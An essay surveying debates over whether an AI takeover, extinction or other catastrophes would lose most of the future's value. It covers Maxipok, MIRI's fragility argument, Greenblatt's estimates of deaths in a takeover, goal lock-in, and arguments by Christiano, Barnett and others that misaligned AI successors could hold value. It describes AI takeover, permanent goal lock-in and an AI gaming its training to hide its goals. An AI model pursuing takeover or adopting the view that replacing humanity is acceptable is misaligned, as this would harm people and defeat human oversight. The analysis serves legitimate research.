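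A commenter on *Against Maxipok* defended convergence by distinguishing two kinds of moral motive. People who want to help chickens and people who want to help cows will keep disagreeing however much they learn. But people who want to do *whatever is in fact right* are uncertain about the same question, so their opinions should converge if they pool what they know. The commenter relies on agreement theorems, but the best known of these assume that everyone starts from the same prior probabilities, and moral disputes may well come from different priors. The commenter also allows that opinions could converge on something false.

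Earlier essays from Forethought, MacAskill's research organisation, had already suggested that full convergence was unlikely. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* describes a near-best future as a very narrow target that society would be very unlikely to hit by default. *Convergence and Compromise* finds the most hope in partial convergence, in which some people reach the right view and then trade with the rest. Under the right conditions, this could produce a mostly great future, but a less successful bargain would produce a future of middling value, which Dichotomy almost rules out.

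If convergence towards a near-best society were strong enough to sway even an immortal dictator, it might also sway a misaligned superintelligence. A takeover would then lose little, while a war that killed everyone would still lose everything unless others took our place. So the argument that convergence makes catastrophes equally bad requires it to work on human societies, including quite bad ones, but not on AIs.

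### Whether the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest

Dichotomy could hold without any convergence if the best things a civilisation could make were enormously better than nearly everything else. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls whatever yields the most moral value per unit of resources "valorium". If only pleasure matters, for example, valorium would be the computer hardware that produces the most pleasure per joule. If valorium is that much better than the alternatives, a civilisation that makes almost anything else produces next to no value in comparison.

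The exact claim is that the likely good uses of resources, leaving out the very best, would yield on average less than a thousandth as much value as the best. The comparison is limited to likely uses because an arrangement of matter can be rare among all the possible ones and still be likely if people aim for it. Nearly every possible arrangement is worthless, but nearly every one is also not a car, and cars are common because people build them deliberately.

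Some of the evidence concerns human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of what he felt before his epileptic seizures were worth ten years of life. Taken literally, this makes those seconds tens of millions of times as good as ordinary ones. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. A factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a thousand, though many people gave higher ratios.

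Work on perception suggests smaller differences. Sensations of light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount of sensation. There is some evidence that pleasant feelings follow the same pattern. MacAskill and Assadi note that the pattern may hold only within one kind of experience. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding a baby is many times better than eating ice cream.

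They also offer a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life, for certain, and three days of the best experience possible followed by neutral feeling for the rest of the ten years. Three days is slightly less than a thousandth of ten years. If the best possible experience were several thousand times better than anything you have known, the three days would be the better choice, but most people will not find that obvious. However, our imagination may be no guide here. Animals evolved to feel terrible pain easily because they can lose all their future offspring within minutes, but there was no similar selection pressure for extreme joy. Beings designed differently might feel joy as intense as our worst pain.

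MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic about the claim, and I think few people could justify more confidence either way on this evidence.

 

### Shared galaxies

Both grounds for Dichotomy assume that a single civilisation with a single aim will shape the future. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that different groups may divide space between them. This division might last indefinitely, because star systems may be far easier to defend than to attack. The distances are vast, and defenders could protect themselves with dust or threaten to destroy what an attacker came for. If the groups that make valorium hold 30 per cent of the galaxies, the future has about 30 per cent of the value it could have had, even if everyone else's galaxies are worth nothing. Individuals might also split their own budgets between valorium and other things.

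A reader commented on *Against Maxipok* that dividing territory among a vast number of groups could support Dichotomy, because differences between the groups would average out. Suppose 10,000 groups hold equal territories and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of using its territory well. The share used well will almost certainly be between 28 and 32 per cent, so survival leads to nearly the same total value every time. But averaging removes only the luck of individual groups, and Dichotomy also requires that nothing we do could raise every group's chance. A treaty or a change in moral outlook before the division could raise that chance from 30 to 33 per cent, which would make the whole future a tenth more valuable.

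### Uncertainty between theories

The other general objection is that nobody knows which of these theories is right. Suppose someone gives 60 per cent credence to Dichotomy and 40 per cent to the view that the future's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between nothing and the best possible. She should put the chance of a future worth between 10 and 90 per cent of the best at about 32 per cent, which is far higher than Dichotomy allows.

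This reasoning fails if the stakes are much greater on the theories that support Dichotomy. If the best futures would be a thousand times better on one theory than on another, the first could dominate the expected value even at low credence. Whether it does depends on how we compare value across moral theories. Theories on which the best futures are enormously good get far more weight if we assume that a stubbed toe is equally bad on every theory, but no extra weight if we assume that the difference in value between the best possible future and nothing is the same on every theory.

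*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that under the first method, the most extreme theory always determines the result and the expected value has no limit. Someone who lets a theory with a thousandfold advantage for valorium outweigh a theory with a tenfold advantage must also consider theories with a hundred-thousandfold and a ten-billionfold advantage, and it would be hard to justify being a hundred times less confident at each step. Defenders of Dichotomy can avoid this only by finding a better method of comparison, and philosophers don't agree on one.

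### If everything but extinction washes out

One possible argument for Maxipok without Dichotomy is that the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values all fade over millions of years, so only extinction has permanent effects. But this argument supports maximising the chance that *human-originating civilisation* survives, and that civilisation would count as surviving if an AI killed everyone and carried on. The AI's future would in the long run be worth about as much as ours, so *m* would be close to 1. A takeover would lose almost nothing, while a war that killed everyone would lose almost everything, so the losses would be about as unequal as possible.

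MacAskill and Assadi think permanent effects this century are at least as likely as extinction. An AI that enforces a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check itself against them, so its goals need not drift the way those of human institutions do. One reader of *Against Maxipok* doubted that this would keep values fixed, because an AI that keeps learning may come to understand the concepts in its goals differently. The doubt is reasonable, since a backup preserves the wording of a goal more easily than its interpretation, but it would take a great deal of drift for every set of initial values to lead to the same outcome.

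### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Several of the published responses accept much of this and still defend maxipok. One reader, commenting on *Against Maxipok*, argued that a rule of thumb should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with the alternatives, not as true or false, so one case in which it fails doesn't refute it. MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges", decisions that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent, such as what legal rights to give digital beings or how to allocate resources in space. The reader objected that they had not shown that working on these would do better on average than following maxipok.

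Another reader pointed out that maxipok is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. This is a good reason for governments to keep the rule even if the theory behind it is wrong, but it doesn't affect how much value each catastrophe would destroy.

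Longtermists seem to have shifted their priorities anyway. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes a shift over the past decade towards dangers such as extreme concentration of power, and complains that few people have written down a justification for it.

### Catastrophes of different sizes

The world-government case compares two futures without a catastrophe, so it leaves open whether catastrophes differ in size. The formula can't settle that either, because it counts every future after a catastrophe as zero. To let them differ, write *Wx* and *Wb* for the expected value of the future if a catastrophe does happen, given the action and the baseline. The overall impact becomes:

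(*Px* − *Pb*)(*Kb* − *Wb*) + *Px*(*Kx* − *Kb*) + (1 − *Px*)(*Wx* − *Wb*)

The last term is the gain from making a catastrophe less bad without making it less likely. Suppose an AI takeover is the only risk and has a 10 per cent chance of happening. Some precaution ensures that the AI, if it takes over, leaves humans a tenth of the galaxies instead of nothing. If value is proportional to resources, the gain is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, the same as the world government achieved by removing the whole risk of extinction from bioterrorism.

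A weaker form of Dichotomy would keep such gains small. The reader who defended maxipok as a rule of thumb suggested that most permanent changes for the worse would leave less than 10 per cent of the value, and so would be existential catastrophes themselves. If that is true and no future is worse than nothing, every such catastrophe loses between 90 and 100 per cent, and the worst is only about 1.1 times as bad as the mildest. Treating the losses as equal would then be a good approximation, even though the strict form of Dichotomy is false.

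The same reader allowed an exception for a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. A takeover could end in such a split if the AI bargained with humans before it was strong enough to ignore them, or if several AIs with different goals took over together. Whether losing half the future is "drastic" enough to be called existential is a question of definition. On the total view, such a takeover would lose half as much as a war that killed everyone, assuming that nobody else would use the universe after the war, so it would have to be twice as likely to have the same expected loss. If an AI's future contained more suffering than happiness, the loss would be greater than from the war, because *m* would be below zero.

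## The view that a misaligned superintelligence would lose the most

The other main view is that a takeover would destroy more value than any war or pandemic could. Its best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI. MIRI says its research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that it would kill everyone, but their argument about lost value would still apply if many people survived the takeover.

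Proponents of this view believe that *m*, the value of the AI's future in the formulas, is close to zero. That alone would make a takeover only as bad as a war that killed everyone and left the universe empty forever. For a takeover to be worse, the war must leave some chance of a valuable future, either because survivors might recover or because someone else might use the resources. So proponents have to show both that the AI's goals would leave out nearly everything we value and that the AI would keep control of the universe, never change its goals and let nobody escape its reach.

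### Why small errors in values might ruin everything

Yudkowsky made the first part of the case in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that any future not shaped by goals with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" (roughly, the standards we use to revise our morals) will contain almost nothing of worth. Human values have many parts, and he thinks losing any one of several would leave the future almost worthless. His example is boredom. A mind that shared all our values except our dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it in every galaxy until the end of time.

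Such a flaw would do limited harm in a person, who has little power and few options. It matters more in a superintelligence because two standards that agree about ordinary cases can disagree completely about extreme ones. If a teacher ranks a class by exam marks and then by understanding, the two lists will look similar, but the surest way to get the highest possible mark is to steal the exam paper beforehand, which takes no understanding of the subject. A superintelligence able to rearrange galaxies would choose among options far stranger than any its makers had thought to test.

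Soares would welcome a civilisation quite unlike ours that found great value in its own goals. He wants human values to mature, and he hopes for friends made of silicon and for aliens who challenge our ideas of what is good. These hopes count against the objection that his view is only human prejudice. But he expects misaligned AI to produce something that even a very tolerant person would find worthless, such as galaxies full of tiny molecular shapes with nobody there to enjoy them.

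Defenders of the view argue that training today's AI systems on human writing need not give them human values, because predicting people requires knowing their values but not sharing them. Even a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips would be excellent at predicting people. An AI might instead come to want something loosely connected with humans, but defenders think far more things of this kind are lifeless than conscious.

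Yudkowsky's claim that almost nothing of worth would remain is probably too strong. One critic points out that octopuses inherited no human morals, yet many of us think an octopus's life is worth less than a human's but more than a paperclip. Evolution tends to produce animals that feel pleasure and pain, so a future run by the descendants of some other animal would probably have value too. This objection gives little reason to expect value from a misaligned AI, which natural selection didn't produce, but it shows that a future can lack human morals and still have value.

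If small errors in values are disastrous, a human-run future might also be worth little, because one person's ideal future might be nearly worthless by another's standards. The unit against which we measure *m* would then be small to begin with. A defender of the view answered that people differ much less than they seem to. He predicted that what he would want after learning and thinking far more would match what everyone else would want after doing the same. Nobody can test this yet, and the doubts about moral convergence apply to it as well.

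### An empty universe and an occupied one

After a war that killed everyone, the stars and their planets would still be there for anyone who came later. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or aliens might arrive. By Ord's figures, they would lose little even if this took 100 million years.

Soares expects that after a takeover, a misaligned AI would turn the universe into a "valueless wasteland", at least up to the borders defended by distant alien superintelligences. Almost any open-ended goal, from proving theorems to making paperclips, is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, so the AI would have a reason to expand into space even if its goal had nothing to do with space. It could use the same kind of probes that humans might have sent.

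A universe occupied by a misaligned superintelligence can be a greater loss than one left empty by nuclear war, even if both are worth nothing at first, because others could still create value in the empty one. If they would have replaced a quarter of the value lost in the war, the takeover destroys that quarter as well.

### Goals that never change

An AI that started out with worthless goals might later acquire better ones. Human regimes have often changed for the better because their rulers died or their subjects rebelled. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any mental task a human can) would make it technologically possible to prevent such changes. According to the paper, AGI could perfectly preserve many kinds of detailed values, and institutions run by AGI could pursue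 those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

Finnveden and colleagues consider threats to a regime including foreign intervention, ageing and death, internal rebellion, and technologies or social changes that favour new values. A digital ruler wouldn't age, and it could run copies of itself in place of subordinates who might rebel. It could also easily store its goals reliably. Suppose it keeps eleven copies of them, compares them once a year, and goes with the majority wherever they differ. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupted between checks, at least six must fail in the same year before the majority is wrong. The chance of that is about 5 in 10¹⁶ a year, or less than one in two million over a billion years.

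The calculation applies to a stored file, but an AI's goals may not exist as a separate file. In an online discussion of the paper, someone defending it noted that if an AI's goals were separate from the rest of its thinking, storing them safely would be enough to keep them stable. If the goals are tangled up with the AI's beliefs and habits, learning could change them. Finnveden and colleagues discuss this drift at length, along with ways to check that an AI remains loyal to its original goals. They argue that lock-in would be possible. A misaligned AI would have an obvious motive to attempt it, since an AI that wants paperclips will get fewer of them if it later stops wanting them.

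The argument from fragility doesn't depend on perfect lock-in. If only a narrow range of goals leads to a valuable future, goals that drift at random will almost never land in it. The AI might make paperclips for the first million years and staples for the next, but *m* would stay near zero. Drift would help only if something pushed the AI towards good values.

### Why hiding and distance wouldn't help

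People can survive many disasters by being far away from them. A nuclear war would hit some countries far harder than others, and a virus can't reach an island that nobody visits. One defender of the MIRI view thinks basically no natural threat could kill everyone once people had spread a little way into space.

A superintelligence could search for the survivors. It might also kill them without searching, because its factories could boil the oceans or take the planet apart for material, and no bunker would protect them. People on Mars would be in danger too, because Mars is only minutes away by radio and would be one of the first places to mine.

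Even a thousand-year head start might not be enough for space colonists to escape a misaligned superintelligence. If they travel at a tenth of the speed of light, they will be 100 light years away when the AI takes over and launches its probes. Probes travelling at half the speed of light would catch up with them 250 years later.

Colonists who travelled as fast as the probes could stay ahead of them, and might then defend the systems where they settled. But they would have to leave before anyone built a misaligned superintelligence. MIRI would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, which is very little time to develop interstellar travel.

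### Soares's four futures

In 2022 Soares compared four scenarios for who ends up controlling our part of the universe. In the first, humans do, with superintelligence aimed at what they would ideally want. In the second, humans somehow never build superintelligence. In the third, a random alien species with its own well-aligned superintelligence arrives tomorrow and takes over. In the fourth, a misaligned AI does.

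Bensinger, who expanded the essay from a shorter draft, asked him how likely each of these was to lead to seven kinds of outcome:

- **Strong utopia** achieves at least 95 per cent of the future's potential value.
- **Weak utopia** falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling our part of the universe with glorious human civilisations.
- **Pretty good** is at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.
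- **Conscious meh** is worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, and it contains a lot of conscious experience.
- **Unconscious meh** is in the same range of value, with little or no conscious experience.
- **Weak dystopia** is worse than an empty universe.
- **Strong dystopia** is about as bad as physics allows.

Soares gave his answers as odds, which come to roughly these percentages:

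| Who controls the future | Strong utopia | Weak utopia | Pretty good | Conscious meh | Unconscious meh | Weak dystopia | Strong dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with aligned superintelligence | ~100 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |
| Humans without superintelligence | 3 | 15 | 21 | 15 | 42 | 3 | ~0 |
| Random aliens with aligned superintelligence | 1 | 1 | 43 | 22 | 27 | 5 | ~0 |
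| Misaligned AI | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | 10 | 90 | ~0 | ~0 |

He called the numbers "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff" and said he had no quantitative model behind them, so they are useful as a record of what he believes but not as evidence that he is right.

The second row looks surprisingly bad because Soares thinks humans without superintelligence would probably lose their territory. He guesses that they have a 50 per cent chance of being overpowered by aliens, a 30 per cent chance of being overpowered by a misaligned AI that aliens built, and a 20 per cent chance of keeping control. If they kept control, he gives them about an 82 per cent chance of at least a weak utopia. The row is a weighted average of these cases, so it depends more on his guesses about aliens than on how well he expects humans to govern themselves.

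The first and last rows fit the view that the outcome of superintelligence is effectively all or nothing and depends on whether we align it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes this view as common among people who expect superintelligence, but argues that we should prepare for many other problems too. Readers of Soares's essay raised similar objections. One said that the first row was true by definition, since it was about a machine that creates good outcomes. Another thought that people might align superintelligence and still use it unwisely, each following their own short-term interests. That reader would cut the chance of a good outcome roughly in half.

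### Why he prefers aliens

Soares gives a random alien species a 46 per cent chance of producing at least a pretty good future, even though its values would not come from human morality, and gives misaligned AI almost no chance. The difference is that aliens would have evolved, and he expects a process broadly like human evolution to produce minds that overlap with ours more than anything like current machine learning would.

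Soares is much less sure that aliens would be conscious. He puts the odds at two or three to one against many advanced alien species having feelings, and gives about a one in four chance that his whole way of thinking about consciousness contains a huge mistake. He argues that something can be powerful without being conscious, using the example of a time machine that, without thinking, tries random actions and resets the universe until it is full of paperclips. One reader replied that the machine would more likely stop because something, such as a falling anvil, had broken its reset mechanism. That would make the machine less formidable than Soares suggests, but it wouldn't mean the machine needs a mind.

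Soares finds it plausible that humans, after enough reflection, would much prefer a universe of evolved aliens living as evolved creatures do over an empty one, even if the aliens were unconscious. He doesn't extend this view to a misaligned AI, although some philosophers think AI minds could themselves have great value.

His ranking doesn't by itself make a takeover much worse than extinction in a war. He suspects, without much confidence, that an alien-run future would have orders of magnitude less value than one run by unaided humans who kept control. If so, *a* is at most about a hundredth. Even if aliens eventually used every star we would have used, a war that killed everyone would still lose 99 per cent of the value, while a takeover would lose 100 per cent. On Soares's guesses, then, a takeover is so much worse than a war because humans might recover from the war. If they had a 90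 per cent chance of recovering, the expected loss from the war would be about a tenth of the loss from the takeover.

### How many people would survive a takeover

The title of the 2025 book suggests that a takeover would leave no survivors. Ryan Greenblatt disputes this in Redwood Research's notes on takeover deaths, which he describes as low-effort and very speculative. He estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50 per cent of the people then alive would die in expectation, with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within 300 years.

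Greenblatt considers three ways people might die. He gives a 15 per cent chance that the AIs' industry causes human extinction as a side effect. Killing people might also help the AIs to seize or keep power, which adds about 5 per cent. Finally, the AIs might have picked up in training a desire to kill people or change them beyond recognition, which adds 4 per cent. These chances total about 25 per cent. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so overall he expects roughly half of all people to die.

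Greenblatt gives the AIs' industrial expansion only a 15 per cent chance of causing extinction because sparing people would take so few resources. The AIs could put everyone in shelters before they boiled the oceans. He thinks this would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and very likely by less than a year, and they would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. This fits Ord's estimate that a year's delay would lose them one part in five billion. If the AIs scanned people's brains and kept them as software instead, Greenblatt thinks the loss might be closer to a trillionth, though he counts this as death unless those people would accept it on reflection.

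An AI that cared about people even slightly might give up that little to keep them alive. It might also do so because aliens it met later might reward it. Greenblatt also considers bargains between civilisations that never meet, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. He originally put the chance of some small motive of this kind at about 85 per cent. Even with such a motive, an impatient AI might refuse to wait, AIs in a race with one another might be unable to risk the delay, or an AI might never get round to protecting people.

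### Whether slight caring is enough

Several readers objected that a billionth of the universe is an enormous amount. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, it is about twenty galaxies. An AI that cared slightly about humans might still prefer the galaxies. One reader compared this with buying fruit. If he values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents, he spends his whole budget on peaches instead of setting aside 1 per cent for apples.

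Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent sets aside some fraction of whatever it has. Few people, even fairly utilitarian ones, would kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He granted that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of all matter would have no reason to spare humans. The reader thought such an AI was more likely, because setting aside a share for each concern is a human habit that doesn't fit agents trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward). We know too little about how a superintelligence would form its goals to say which of them is right.

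Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic. He put the chance that an AI would care enough about people for their own sake to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping them alive at about 35 per cent. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35 per cent. He still thought that trade gave an AI a good reason to spare people, but Soares doubted this. Soares also expected any weak preference about humans to become distorted, so that the AI would be unlikely to want the people who actually exist.

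Yet they agree that rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best leave humans as something like zoo animals, and Soares welcomed this agreement in his reply. Greenblatt adds that whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10 or 90 per cent shouldn't much affect what we do.

His advice makes sense if nearly all the value is in distant galaxies. If the AI spared everyone and gave humanity the Sun for as long as it shines, humans would keep at most one part in 10²¹ of what they might have had, because at least 10²¹ stars are within reach. But for someone with a person-affecting view, the survival of eight billion people is most of what matters, so the difference between Greenblatt's view and the book's is very large.

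### AIs that stay at home, bargain or share

The argument is weaker if the AI never expands, perhaps because it does not care about resources or dislikes change. Greenblatt thinks this would make little difference if several AIs held power, because one that wanted to expand would do so unless the others agreed to stop it. But suppose half of all takeovers ended with an AI that stayed on Earth and kept humans there too. Other civilisations could still use the rest of the universe, as they could after a war without recovery. If they would replace a quarter of the value, and an AI that expanded would produce none, the average takeover would lose 87.5 per cent of the value. A war with a 90 per cent chance of recovery would lose 7.5 per cent.

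If several AIs took over together, they might divide the universe instead of fighting over it. If ten AIs took equal shares and one of them wanted roughly what we want, *m* would be about 0.1 even if the other nine produced nothing of value. The more AIs there are, the better the chance that at least one has decent goals. But Greenblatt notes that competing AIs might kill more people, since one of them might gain from releasing a pandemic or might not dare to slow its factories.

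A single AI might also leave humanity part of the universe. If value grows in proportion to resources, that part would have to be at least nine tenths for a takeover to be no worse than a war with a 90 per cent chance of recovery. Giving us the whole Milky Way would preserve only one part in 20 billion of the value. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 30 per cent chance that AIs would have a much stronger motive to keep people alive, strong enough that they would give up more than a thousandth of their resources. Even if they gave humans a thousandth to use as they liked in those cases, the average value of *m* would rise by only 0.0003.

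Bargaining could do more than divide territory if the parties wanted very different things. A reader of Soares's essay imagined a deal between humans and aliens who want matter in a certain shape. The humans build their computers from matter in that shape, and the aliens adjust their own computations so that they become joyful and conscious. Each side gives up almost nothing, and the universe becomes many times more valuable to both. An AI could make the same adjustment while giving up little, but humans who had lost all power would have nothing to offer in return. They would need to make the deal before the takeover, or rely on some other AI or alien civilisation to make it for them.

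## The view that an AI-run future could keep much of the value

Some writers think that *m*, the value of a misaligned AI's future, may be well above zero. Even if an AI's makers fail to give it the goals they intended, its goals may not be bad, and the civilisation it builds could include happy beings. If *m* is high enough, a takeover that kills everyone would destroy less value than a war that kills everyone, because the war might leave no civilisation.

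The argument assumes three things. First, AI minds can have wellbeing, since otherwise an AI-run universe would contain nothing that counts on the total view. Second, the AI's goals would lead it to create minds whose lives go well, perhaps because it learned human ideas about what is worth having from its training data. Third, being human carries no special moral weight, so a happy AI counts as much as an equally happy person.

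### Christiano's good successors

The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote in 2018 that if AI systems spread through the universe and achieve their goals, this could be good either because they are doing what humans want or because it is valuable for them to flourish on their own terms. He worked mostly on the first possibility and considered the second a plausible plan B. His best guess was that the second would recover 25 per cent of the expected value lost by building unaligned AI, which roughly means an *m* of 0.25. He added that more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

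Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If an aligned AI's future is worth 1 and an empty universe 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor needs an *m* of at least 0.9. An average of 0.25 could therefore mean that most unaligned AIs would produce almost no value while a minority would be nearly as good as we are.

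Christiano warns against confusing whether an AI deserves our concern because it can suffer with whether we should be glad to see its preferences satisfied. A conscious AI that we ought to treat kindly could still want to fill the galaxies with something worthless. Its preferences matter more for the long-run future because they would determine what those galaxies contain. Christiano finds it as accurate to compare AI to a company as to humanity's child, which is how people who expect to like whatever AI chooses tend to think of it. An automated PepsiCo might spread through space maximising some strange analogue of profit, and it might be better than humans at seeming human.

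Christiano's example of an unaligned AI worth trusting is deliberately far-fetched. Engineers simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and hand over control. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own planet and receive another inside someone else's simulation, and all would avoid the 10 per cent risk of extinction. To stop ruthless civilisations from keeping one planet and gaining a second, the engineers would first test whether the simulated people would make the same offer if the roles were reversed. Christiano calls the scheme "completely insane" and a hopeless way to build an AI. But he doubts that the moral value of a civilisation depends on small details of its origin, such as whether its planet is 10 per cent smaller than ours.

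One reader objected that we would trust the simulated people only because we expected them to share our basic values, which would make them aligned, though by an unusual route. The example is also weak evidence about the AI that companies are likely to build, which will not have evolved in a simulated world. Christiano would much rather build an aligned AI, because humanity could then take its time and still create other kinds of mind later.

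### Shiller's designed successors

In his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that humanity should one day make way for artificial creatures with better lives. He assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant respect, including consciousness and the capacity for joy and love, and that we can fairly easily leave out human vices. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made anyone happy, so we age, we want things we can't have, and we are often cruel.

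Shiller adds the moral principle that we should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if our choice changes who those future beings are. He defends it by comparing it to a principle most people accept, that we should not greatly harm future generations for a small gain of our own, whoever they turn out to be. He finds no good reason to accept the principle about harms and reject the one about benefits.

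He concludes that if artificial creatures could get more wellbeing out of the same land, energy and materials, it would be good and decent to give them those resources and let humanity dwindle over several generations. One objection is that we could improve human beings instead. He replies that designing a mind from scratch is probably easier than repairing one that evolution produced, and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. He adds that if the species itself has value, we could keep a small number of humans.

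On these assumptions, an AI-run future could be worth more than a human-run one, so *m* can exceed 1. However, Shiller's successors have good lives because someone designed them to, and nobody chooses the traits of a misaligned AI. He also says his argument doesn't justify replacing living people against their will. The argument supports the premise that our species has no special weight, but gives no reason to expect a misaligned AI to value anyone's wellbeing.

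### Barnett's case for parity

Matthew Barnett's argument in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* comes closest to the case of a takeover. He considers the AIs that people might build by default if they fail to solve alignment. On the total view, he thinks alignment work may be roughly neutral in value, because AIs will probably satisfy their preferences whether or not those match ours. That puts *m* near 1, with a good chance that it is higher.

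He expects such AIs to be conscious. Many people believe humans and octopuses are both conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If they are right, consciousness has arisen at least twice in very different nervous systems, so it is unlikely to be rare. Leading theories also describe consciousness in terms that could apply to machines. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious of information when it broadcasts that information to many specialised processes at once.

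On this view, an AI-run future could have value even if the AI's goals were not noble. People can get satisfaction from owning a luxury wristwatch, and Barnett sees no great moral difference between wanting a watch and wanting a paperclip. A civilisation of conscious paperclip-makers might enjoy its work. He also doubts that an AI's goals would be as strange as making paperclips, because developers train AIs largely on human data, which is full of human ideas about what matters.

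Barnett also argues that we should expect less of humans. Few people are total utilitarians, and people in most countries are having fewer children. Humans create other conscious beings mostly for food. They also like to preserve nature, whereas an AI might use the same land for data centres running immense numbers of happy minds. Barnett expects people who control aligned AI to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families. A few billion very rich humans might have less total wellbeing than a far larger population of AIs that each consume less.

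Even on this view, a takeover could still harm people alive today. Barnett agrees that alignment is clearly valuable to them, and he thinks human extinction would be bad mainly because everyone would die. But he rejects the wish to preserve humanity for its own sake, which he considers discrimination based on species.

Someone less sure about machine consciousness might put the chance that the AIs are conscious at 70 per cent. If an AI-run future would otherwise be as good as ours, *m* would be 0.7, and a takeover would lose 30 per cent of the expected value. Doubt about consciousness would have to be very strong to bring *m* close to zero on its own, but a similar amount of doubt about what the AIs would try to create can lower *m* much more.

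### Happiness as an aim and as a side effect

Greenblatt estimates fewer deaths in a takeover than MIRI does, but he rejects Barnett's conclusion. He expects nearly all the value in the future to come from people who deliberately try to create it. A computer designed to produce the best possible lives could hold far more wellbeing than one that runs a factory and happens to be conscious. On this view, the value of the future depends on how much of the universe goes to those trying to do good, and on what they think is good.

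That share could be large even if few people care. Suppose people who want to use vast amounts of computing for the good of others hold 10 per cent of wealth, and people who compete for status hold the rest. The status-seekers might bid enormous sums for land on Earth or the most beautiful stars, but they would have little interest in the remaining galaxies, which the altruists could buy cheaply.

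Greenblatt expects people who reflect carefully for a very long time to end up with views substantially like his own, but he expects much less agreement with AIs. Even an AI that sincerely tried to create good experiences might have a different idea of which experiences are best. By his standards, its efforts could easily yield a hundredth as much value per unit of computing, or less, so a benevolent AI could still have an *m* of 0.01.

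Barnett replied that happiness an AI creates for itself is worth as much as happiness others create for it. Greenblatt answered that selfish beings have little reason to multiply. Ten billion people who only wanted to enjoy themselves would use the universe very inefficiently, and selfish AIs might too. He also thinks current training methods are likely to make AIs care about causing certain outcomes rather than about having pleasant experiences.

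Another reader of Barnett's essay put the case for human control into a simple model:

1. A million sets of values are compatible with the moral concepts that humans and AIs share.
2. Humans hold a thousand of them, one of which is total utilitarianism, and give each equal weight.
3. A misaligned AI picks its values at random from the million.

Total utilitarianism then gets a thousandth of the weight in a human-run future and, on average, a millionth in an AI-run future. For a total utilitarian, *m* is therefore 0.001, even though the AI is as moral as humans by any neutral standard. Utilitarianism does better under people who include some utilitarians than under an AI whose values are drawn afresh.

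Barnett answered that children's values are also drawn anew. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a school of thought 500 years ago, and future generations may abandon it. The reader accepted that human values drift but expected to share much more with future humans than with an AI. The size of that difference depends on the third assumption, that the AI picks its values at random. If training on human data gave the AI an even chance of having the same mixture of values as humans, *m* would rise from 0.001 to about 0.5.

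### The habits that training rewards

An AI could learn human moral ideas from its data and still care about something else, because later training rewards particular behaviour. The fullest discussion of how this would affect a takeover's value is Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a research note for Forethought that he describes as rough. The AI models he had in mind were patient, honest and kind, which he attributes to training that rewarded them for being helpful, harmless and honest.

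Davidson expects future models to learn much more from automatically scored tasks, such as programming and playing games. These tasks could teach an AI to keep projects on schedule, write well-organised code, use resources efficiently, and do nothing unnecessary. These traits are useful in an employee, but if they became the final goals of an AI that controlled the universe, the result could be an orderly universe with no one in it. Davidson doesn't expect a total loss, because developers would still do some training for kindness. He thinks such AIs might waste large parts of the future but would still create a lot of value.

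Several readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* were less hopeful. One pointed out that AI systems often learn goals their trainers didn't intend. For example, a system meant to recognise tumours learned to recognise the rulers beside them in the photographs. Researchers can usually describe such mistakes in human terms when the task is simple, but the reader expected describing them to become harder as systems grow more complex.

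Another reader objected, more fundamentally, that an AI clever enough to understand its training would behave well to get a high reward, whatever its goals were, so the training could not favour good goals over bad ones. If that is right, human data can shape an AI's values only until the AI reaches this level of ability, and much depends on what it cares about by then.

### What a takeover selects for

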